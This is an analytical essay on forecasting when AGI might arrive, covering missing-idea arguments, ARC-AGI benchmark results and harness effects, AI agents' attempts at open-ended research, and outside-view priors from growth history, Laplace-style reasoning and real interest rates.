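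The commenter says the argument alone shouldn't raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%, and would put the chance at around 20% if progress with current methods fizzled out. A sceptic replied that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, and asked why the computation in a human lifetime should be the relevant amount when evolution used so much more. The commenter answered that evolution was extremely wasteful and that both amounts deserve some weight.

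Byrnes's estimates make it unlikely that the cost of experiments is holding back the search for the missing ideas. At the 2025 price, a training run of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP costs about $2,000 and one of 6 × 10²² FLOP costs $40,000, so universities can afford many runs. If cost were the bottleneck, a compute-anchored model would at least be right that more expensive chips would delay AGI. Byrnes thinks progress depends instead on researchers who try out small models and publish what they find.

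History partly supports him. Sutskever has pointed out that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs of the kind available in 2017, a tiny amount of hardware by current standards. But small tests can miss an idea whose advantage grows with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage does grow this way.

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes also guesses that scaling currently trades off against algorithmic progress, so a pause on giant training runs would make algorithms improve faster. A ten-year freeze on physical compute, which lowered the fitted model's forecast in the earlier example, would presumably raise his. A compute-anchored model can't reproduce this, because freezing one part of effective compute can only delay AGI unless the user also speeds up algorithmic progress by hand.

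*New Paradigms Won't Save You* suggests how this might happen. Alexander thinks leading laboratories won't risk much on a new kind of AI while language models still improve with scale. If the improvement stopped, the laboratories would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, then resume scaling with whichever one worked. He concludes that current trends are the best guide to AI progress even if language models never reach AGI, since the next method would start from where they stopped and improve at about the same rate.

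Neither Byrnes nor Alexander gives data on how laboratories divide their effort. Alexander's conclusion also requires that the right proposal already exist. If Byrnes is right about the computation needed, the new method wouldn't continue the old trend, because it would reach AGI with less computation than developers were using years ago.

### Dating an idea by how long people have waited

Alexander also argues that a missing idea may not take long to arrive. He is answering people who infer that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so by this rule we should expect to wait about nine more for an equally important advance, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as important as modern deep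 learning, which he dates to 2010, the expected wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

The formula behind these numbers is

P(waiting more than s further years) = t / (t + s)

where t is the number of years since the last such advance. Setting the right-hand side to 75% gives s = t/3. The reasoning is that today could fall anywhere in the gap between two advances, so there is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of it. If we are, the time left is at most a third of the time that has already passed. The formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next Transformer.

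Under this rule, the yearly chance of the advance falls as the wait goes on. It is 10% in the first year, but would be about 5% after nine more years without success. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than the formula's estimate, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI will increasingly help them, so he treats the estimate as an upper bound.

But the result depends heavily on which past advance we count from. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason step by step in 2024. The 25% point is eight months away if we count from 2024 and more than 20 years away if we count from the 1950s. He rules out the oldest starting points because the brain is a neural network and deep learning looks like a reasonable way to imitate how it learns.

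Byrnes doesn't accept the second part of this. In 2023 he leaned towards a design outside deep learning, noting that the brain's networks aren't "deep" in the usual sense. If we count from the 1950s, Alexander's formula gives a median of about 70 years for Byrnes's algorithm, far longer than Byrnes expects. If we count from the Transformer, it gives a 31% chance by 2030, sooner than Byrnes expects. To choose between these starting points, we must first decide how different AGI will be from current AI, which is what the two sides disagree about.

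The next big advance may also not be the one that AGI needs. If each advance of this size has probability p of being the right one, the 25% point moves from t/3 to t/(3p). For example, if p is one half, a 25% point of three years becomes six years.

Several advances may be necessary, one after another. We can get Alexander's formula by assuming that advances arrive at a constant average rate that nobody knows, with a suitable spread of probability over the possible rates. On that assumption, the chance that k advances all arrive in sequence within s years is

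(s / (t + s))ᵏ

which gives these waiting times:

| Advances needed | 25% chance, counting from the Transformer | 50% chance, counting from the Transformer | 25% chance, counting from deep learning | 50% chance, counting from deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 years | 9 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Two | 9 years | 22 years | 16 years | 39 years |
| Three | 15 years | 35 years | 27 years | 62 years |

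If AGI needs two advances as big as the Transformer, the chance of getting both within three years is about 6%, so Alexander's early dates require that just one idea is missing.

Byrnes also thinks that one algorithm produces most of the brain's intelligence, but a commenter on his essay suggested that the brain might use something like 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation was presumably useful by itself, and AI researchers would see gradual progress as they found them. Byrnes replied that researchers already know about many of the brain's other components, such as its feedback loops, and that AI based on the brain won't look impressive until it is nearly finished. Another commenter compared the search to copying a steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder working machines, but a copy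 may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

The number of missing ideas also affects how well a compute-based model can represent this view. If ideas arrive at random, a single idea with an average wait of 20 years could come next year or in 50 years. Twenty ideas that arrive at an average of one a year also take 20 years on average, but the typical error is only about four and a half years. Someone who expects many small ideas can therefore treat them as a steady trend, as Cotra does with algorithmic progress. The trend would still have to depend on computing power in the way her model assumes.

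## Whether the abilities said to be missing have appeared

Anyone who thinks AGI requires a new idea should be able to name an ability that existing AI lacks and that more compute won't provide. Most critics have named one, but few have built a test for it. The main exception is the AI researcher François Chollet. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles meant to defeat systems that rely on memorised patterns, and he later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test and its two successors. AI systems now solve nearly all the puzzles in all three, but people disagree about what this proves.

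### Chollet's three tests

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not how many it already has. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains his and his colleagues' view that a base model (a language model without extra reasoning at run time) can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data, so more training gives it more patterns but doesn't help with a problem unlike any in that data. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet accepts that falling computing costs drove most of the breakthroughs of the 2010s, but thinks this success led people to confuse memorised skills with general intelligence.

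In ARC-AGI-1, the first test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules and take people about five minutes each.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. Before its release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed the new abilities it would require as exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. The score for each level compares the AI with a typical person who completed it:

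score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%, and one that finishes every level with twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. A low score can therefore hide some ability, but the early failures were real. When the foundation examined replays for ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it found models that saw what an action did but missed the general rule, or took the game for a different one from their training data. Some beat a level and learned nothing they could use on the next.

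| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
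| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

### How Chollet's prediction did

Chollet's prediction held up very well for four years. Developers trained far larger models between GPT-3 and GPT-4o but gained only five percentage points on ARC-AGI-1. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

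Chollet's side can say that o3 confirmed the prediction. Base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so scaling up pretraining hadn't been enough, and progress came when developers added run-time reasoning. The other side can say that o3 is a language model that uses more computation. Giving o3 172 times as much run-time computation roughly halved its errors, raising its score to 87.5%.

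Both descriptions are accurate, because Chollet had made a narrow prediction and a broad one. The narrow one, that pretraining alone wouldn't solve these puzzles, has held up. The broad one, that language models were a dead end on the way to AGI, has held up much less well. He made it in 2024, as Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, and the system that beat his test a few months later was still built on a language model.

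The foundation's contests give the narrow prediction some further support. The winning entry in 2024 scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training, in which a network adjusts itself on the examples in each puzzle before answering. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a network of only 4 billion adjustable numbers, while the much more expensive o3 scored about 3%. On these puzzles, a good method mattered more than a large network. But the winning teams built their systems specifically for the puzzles, so their scores are weak evidence of general ability.

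The same worry applies to the later scores of general-purpose models. A developer can use a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the ones that worked. The foundation believes that leading models have been trained in something like this way, deliberately or not. In its tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the puzzles' code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. The 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore partly reflect training on similar puzzles.

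### What the harness contributed

A harness is the software around a model. In ARC-AGI-3, it passes the model the state of the game, sends back the model's moves, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The foundation originally refused to use any special harness for official scores, because a good one can contain its designer's solution. In one variant of a known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built by hand and 0% without it. In a different game, it scored 0% either way.

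OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the official setup was also distorting the results. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the earlier conversation instead of dropping messages, a technique called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output.

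Chollet largely accepted this. In a response reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that a harness is off limits if it was built for the test or contains knowledge of the test, but that general settings every customer can use are fair. The foundation now publishes two scores, one from its Standard harness, which lets every model carry forward any notes it writes, and one from its Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own tools for keeping reasoning and summarising.

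ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

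But Astra's 99.9% score must be due mostly to the model rather than the harness. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol much the same two features, and it scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones in Astra's official test.

The harness gap shows that memory matters a great deal. A person playing under the Standard conditions would have a notebook but no memory of their earlier thoughts. The Provider Adapter removes this handicap without telling the model anything about the games, so the model still has to explore them and infer their rules. But memory was on the foundation's list of required abilities, and engineers supplied part of it here. The foundation thinks a future AGI should manage under the Standard conditions too.

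Even 62.7% is high by human standards, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. "Humans can solve 100%" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. The foundation admits it had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games, a prediction that proved wrong within six months.

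### Whether the gains came from compute or ideas

OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without dividing the credit between them. Outsiders can only make guesses from the pattern of scores, and each likely cause would enter a compute-anchored model differently:

| Possible cause | Evidence from the tests | Entry in a compute-anchored model |
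|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Five points gained from GPT-3 to GPT-4o | Physical training compute |
| Reasoning at run time | o3's jump to 75.7% | A sudden gain in algorithmic efficiency, with higher running costs |
| Reinforcement learning on similar tasks | Opus 5's uneven gains on other puzzles | Training compute, as far as the skill carries over to other work |
| A better harness | Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% | A gain in algorithmic efficiency without new training |

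The third cause is the hardest to judge. The foundation attributed Opus 5's lead in July to better logical reasoning, but Guanghan Ning also tested the model on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says training on puzzles of the same genre would produce this pattern, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

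A forecaster with a graph of effective compute would have had no reason to expect the jump in scores. The best Standard score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in roughly six months, during which effective compute would have grown about 3.3-fold at the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year. The forecaster can say afterwards that compute had passed the amount the games require, but a new training method introduced in those months would explain the rise equally well. Only an experiment that varied compute and training method separately could distinguish the two explanations.

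Astra's score of 96.7% with reasoning turned off also complicates Chollet's account, since he credits run-time reasoning with the first real progress. But OpenAI had already trained Astra with reinforcement learning, so it was not a base model even with reasoning off. It could also presumably still do some of its working in the replies it carried from one move to the next.

### Learning on the job

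Sutton and Patel complain that language models don't keep learning from experience. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether they can do this over a short period. In spring 2026, models beat levels without learning the game, much as Sutton would have expected. By September, Astra was recording how each game worked in its own compact notation and using these notes to plan. If Sutton means that such a system can't learn from the results of its own actions at all, he is wrong.

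But a person can finish one of these games in about 20 minutes, and Patel is talking about months in a job. Astra's network doesn't change while it plays, so whatever it learns has to fit into its notes, its stored reasoning and the summaries. If those records are enough for a job, nobody needs a new idea, but better summaries won't capture anything an employee learns that can't be written down.

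The evidence from longer periods is weaker and less favourable to AI. Ou and Burnham of Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play a complex board game 30 times, with a scratchpad for the lessons they learned. None improved. This is a useful test because the models had to carry lessons from one game to the next, as an employee does between projects. However, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, so the experiment needs repeating with a model that can learn within a game. Astra might fail it too, but the older models' failure is poor evidence that it would.

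### Open-ended research

The case for a missing ability is stronger in research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented computers to produce a publishable paper on each. The original authors then reviewed the results.

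The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The researchers' colleagues had expected less. Nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

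The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the authors had first tried, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The agents received AI reviews that identified many of the faults human reviewers later found, and their own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

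A second run of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, failed in similar ways. The model did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before scaling up any solution. OpenAI says the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. It may have done better there because mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, while researchers have no comparable way to tell which question to pursue or when to give up on an approach.

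The foundation had claimed more generally in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. The results from Kirgis and colleagues fit this claim well, because the agents succeeded at the engineering, where a program either runs or crashes, and failed at judging what was worth doing.

Two papers are a very small sample, however. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. They also released the reviews and most of the records so that others could check their judgment. The papers seem bad enough that blind reviewers would probably have rejected them too.

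It is less clear whether the failure means an idea is missing. Earlier trials without run-time reasoning produced much worse papers, so more computation helped. The team thinks more reasoning might help further but more time or money wouldn't. Its members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or simply stuck to their first conclusions. If the AI reviews are accurate, developers could use them as feedback in training, and research would become more like the tasks that AI already does well. But two bad papers can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good ones.

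The agents also lost track of explicit instructions, such as page limits, as their programs summarised earlier work to save space. Similar summaries helped Astra finish its games. Kirgis and colleagues haven't tested Astra, but for the models they did test, keeping the important facts through a six-day project is evidently harder than keeping them through a 20-minute game.

### Predictions that are hard to score

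LeCun doubts that language models can learn a world model or plan properly. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games listed objects, rules and a planned order of actions. LeCun was wrong if he meant that such a system can't model an unfamiliar environment or plan in it. If he meant the physical world, the games hardly test his claim, because they take place on small grids where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A test of his view would have to specify the environment in advance.

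Marcus's prediction that AGI will combine neural networks with symbolic rules has a similar problem. The foundation also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict how the guards would move. Because Marcus's prediction doesn't specify who has to build the symbolic part, a critic could argue that a neural network learned to use symbols by itself, while Marcus could argue that a network working with symbolic programs is the hybrid he called for.

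Sutskever said that another hundredfold increase in scale wouldn't transform everything, without saying how much change would count as a transformation. Chollet's remark that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years can't be tested at all, because it compares our world with one in which the company acted differently.

Byrnes sets a clearer standard: founding and growing a company without human help. If a language model met it, his view of language models would be wrong. None has yet, but he says none ever will, so the continued absence of such a company cannot establish that he is right. Patel gives even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032. It is too early to score this, and we will learn little about his judgment from a single even-odds forecast, whatever the outcome.

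Passing a test can refute a claim about one ability, but not the general claim that something is missing. The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and builds a new test when AI passes the old one. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove that anybody had achieved AGI. That position is reasonable for games with fixed rules, but real jobs are a separate question. As of late October, OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of economically useful work (EconoTimes, 2026).

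AI systems quickly learned to solve the puzzles in Chollet's tests, but that pace may be a poor guide to how long the remaining abilities will take. Those tests have automatic scoring, which also makes the skills easy to train. Scoring a research project or several months of work takes far more effort, so the abilities still missing may be the ones that developers find hardest to train.

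## The objection that economic history and base rates should come first

Someone can accept every measurement of AI progress and still doubt that AGI will arrive within decades, because changes that large have been rare. On this view, a forecaster should first use how often comparable changes have happened to set a prior, the probability they hold before looking at the details of the case. A detailed model such as Cotra's can then move them only part of the way from the prior to the model's forecast, because a calculation with many uncertain steps can easily go wrong without its builder noticing.

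Taking the outside view means forecasting from how often similar things happened before, without a causal model of the case. The past cases a forecaster counts as similar are called the reference class. People have built outside views of AGI from the history of economic growth and the track record of ambitious research. Others have looked at government bond prices, which reflect what investors expect.

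### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked for earlier changes of a comparable size in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he kept revising until 2000. He took estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes, fit them well. The May 2000 version gives these figures:

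| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Doublings of world output in this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, rather than every 6.3 years as in his fit. He said this was because the change from farming to industry was slow and still only half complete. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11% a year, but the world economy still grows at about 3%, so this part of the fit now looks doubtful.

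Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that if the next jump is as big as one of the earlier ones, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

He was much less sure when this would happen. Judging by how many times output doubled during each of the two previous modes, the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996. When he counted only the growth of the mode's own part of the economy, he got 2067 or 2075. A comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans gave 2072 by the first method and 2120 by the second.

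Hanson tested his approach by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. A simpler version with four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the shift to industry forty years too late. He concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

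His wording became more cautious over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short message to a mailing list, he thought a faster growth mode might begin within about 50 years. By December 2000, in the final version of the paper, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" one within a century (Hanson, 2000). A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since nobody who hears it will be alive to check.

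Hanson's history therefore only partly supports the sceptics. It shows that such changes are rare, but it also suggests that another could come this century. It does not identify AI as the cause of the next change. Hanson pointed instead to Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts of when computers would match the brain, which are the kind of estimate that the outside view was meant to avoid. AGI might also arrive years before growth speeds up if businesses are slow to adopt it.

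### Counting the years without AGI

Before building the model in which AI speeds up its own development, Davidson wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) to try to work out what someone should believe about AGI if they knew almost nothing about the technology. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and that they haven't built AGI yet. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

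He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which nobody should have believed about such an ambitious project.

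Davidson's solution is to let the user choose the chance of success in the first year, p. After n years of failure, the chance in the next year is

1 / (1/p + n).

He prefers p = 1/300, which means even odds of success within 299 years. After 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1/364, so the chance of another failure is 363/364. The following year it is 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 in the sixteenth year. When we multiply these sixteen fractions, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

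P(AGI by 2036) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%.

The 64 years of failure lower the estimated chance of AGI per year only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the result depends mostly on p, the initial estimate. Anyone who expected AGI to take centuries shouldn't be very discouraged by the first few decades without it.

It also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson repeated the calculation with each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and again with each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run:

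| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, p = 1/1000 | AGI by 2036, p = 1/300 | AGI by 2036, p = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson converted each yearly p into an equivalent chance for the other kinds of trial. The number of researchers matters because AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so it had more trials a year than a typical field. Computation was growing faster still. He then combined the different versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other settings he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

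By the end of 2026, the calendar version will include 70 failures and give a 2.6% chance (1 − 369/379) of AGI in the ten years to 2036. The estimate has fallen since 2020, even though AI went from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, because the only evidence the rule uses is that nobody has built AGI. Davidson lists this as a weakness, noting that for some people the most important evidence is how close we are to AGI and how fast we are approaching it. He meant the result as a starting point for people to update with such evidence.

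A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, went further and called the method useless, because AI research had no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson can avoid part of this problem by setting p so that the chance of success over the first twenty years is, say, 10%. It then hardly matters whether a trial lasts a month or a year, but he still needs a reason for choosing 10%.

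### What real interest rates imply

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed an outside view that doesn't need similar cases. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be much higher. They later developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

It rests on a standard equation in economics:

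r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. ρ is how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have hardly any. Fewer people then want to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher interest. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that this should affect even assets not directly connected to AI, such as US government bonds.

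There is some evidence that people behave this way. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues also found that real interest rates in four rich countries tended to be higher before periods of faster growth, though they ran no formal statistical tests and had only a few decades of data.

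They then calculated how much various beliefs about AI should add to the 30-year real rate:

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 dates) | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

These figures assume a 15% chance that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone, but changing that to 0% or 100% makes little difference. At the end of 2022 the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors firmly rejected the prospect of transformative AI within ten years and didn't seem to think it very likely within thirty or even fifty.

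Rates have risen a lot since then. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for that term since October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). The yield on ten-year bonds reached 2.903% at an auction on 19 November, the highest since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026, a German market report).

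The 30-year rate has therefore risen by about 1.4 points since Chow and colleagues wrote, slightly more than they would predict if investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance by 2043. But many other things could explain the rise. Enna blames the war in Iran, which pushed up inflation, and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. The war can't explain most of the rise, since the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) shows the rate was already 2.58% in December 2025. The investment firm DoubleLine, in *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields*, lists government debt, ageing populations and the demand for capital from AI, defence and energy. Building data centres raises the demand for loans even if investors expect only ordinary profits from AI.

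The level of the rate is no easier to interpret. The equation predicts 2.8% if nobody expects transformative AI, so expectations about AI would need to explain only 0.17 percentage points of a 2.97% rate. A high rate also doesn't mean that investors are right about growth. The ten-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, when investors hoped the internet would make the economy grow faster, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields*, but no explosive growth followed.

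Some critics question the equation itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly gives people more of what they already buy, extra money will be worth less to them later, as the equation assumes. But if it produces things nobody can buy today, such as a much longer life, people might save more to afford them, and interest rates might not rise.

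Markets may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks so can make money by betting that rates will rise, and they estimated that $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone. Someone who made that bet in January 2023 has probably done well, though not necessarily because of AI. But the bet could have lost money for years before paying off, and might never pay off if AI killed everyone before other investors noticed the danger. People who fear this could borrow and spend the money now, though few can borrow as cheaply as a government. Traders are good at using information that will soon affect prices, but it's much less clear that they can foresee a new technology decades ahead. Chow and colleagues themselves called for more research on how well markets forecast over long periods.

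### Why a prior is not a parameter

Cotra's spreadsheet has no cell for a prior of this kind. Its parameters determine how likely transformative AI is in each year, whereas the prior determines how far to believe that answer. To apply it, the forecaster has to start from the odds of AGI arriving by some date and multiply them by the strength of the evidence:

new odds = prior odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if AGI is near) / (chance of seeing it if AGI is not near)

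A probability of 4% is odds of 1 to 24, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. To move from 4% to 50%, a forecaster therefore needs evidence that is 24 times more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's combined estimate of 8% needs a factor of 11.5, and one who starts from his compute-based estimate of 15% needs a factor of less than 6.

A medical test that detects 96% of cases and gives a false alarm for 4% of healthy people provides evidence with a factor of 24, so a factor that size isn't extraordinary. But nobody knows the equivalent error rates for an AI forecast. Suppose an impressive test result was certain if AGI was near and had a one in four chance if it wasn't. The factor would then be only 4, which would raise a probability of 4% to about 14%. A second result like this would raise it to 40%, but only if the two were independent, and a model that does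 well on one test often does well on others for the same reasons.

The forecaster must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Davidson lowered his estimate because nobody had built AGI by 2020, and Cotra reduced the probability of low training requirements for a similar reason.

A simpler way to use both approaches is to average them. Suppose a compute-anchored model gives a 50% chance by 2036, the prior gives 4%, and a forecaster puts a quarter of their weight on the model. Their forecast is

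0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 4% = 15.5%.

The forecaster could get the same number by raising the model's training requirement until it gave 15.5%, but the two forecasts would respond differently to new evidence. If new measurements of effective compute pushed the original model up to 90%, the forecaster would move only to 25.5%. Even if that model gave 100%, they would stop at 28% unless something also made them trust it more. With the raised requirement, enough growth in effective compute would take the model's forecast close to 100%.

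One version of Davidson's prior can, however, go into a compute-anchored model. It treats each 1% increase in training computation as a trial, which gives a probability distribution for how much computation AGI needs. A user can enter this distribution as the training requirement, with algorithmic progress switched off because Davidson counts only physical computation. A ten-year freeze on computation would then stop the trials, just as it would stop progress in the model. The version that treats each calendar year as a trial would be unaffected by the freeze, as would the forecast of someone who thinks AGI depends on a new idea.

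### How the reference class decides the answer

Davidson had to find his 1/300 somewhere, and different reference classes gave different numbers. With 64 failures, his rule turns them into these forecasts:

| Reference class | First-year chance, p | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field tries to build, cautious reading | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% |
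| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% |

He considers the first class the most relevant. He lists 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. Because people remember successes better than failures, he assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century. The best data are for mathematical conjectures, which he thinks resemble AGI least. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says that someone could reasonably choose a value of p at least three times higher or lower.

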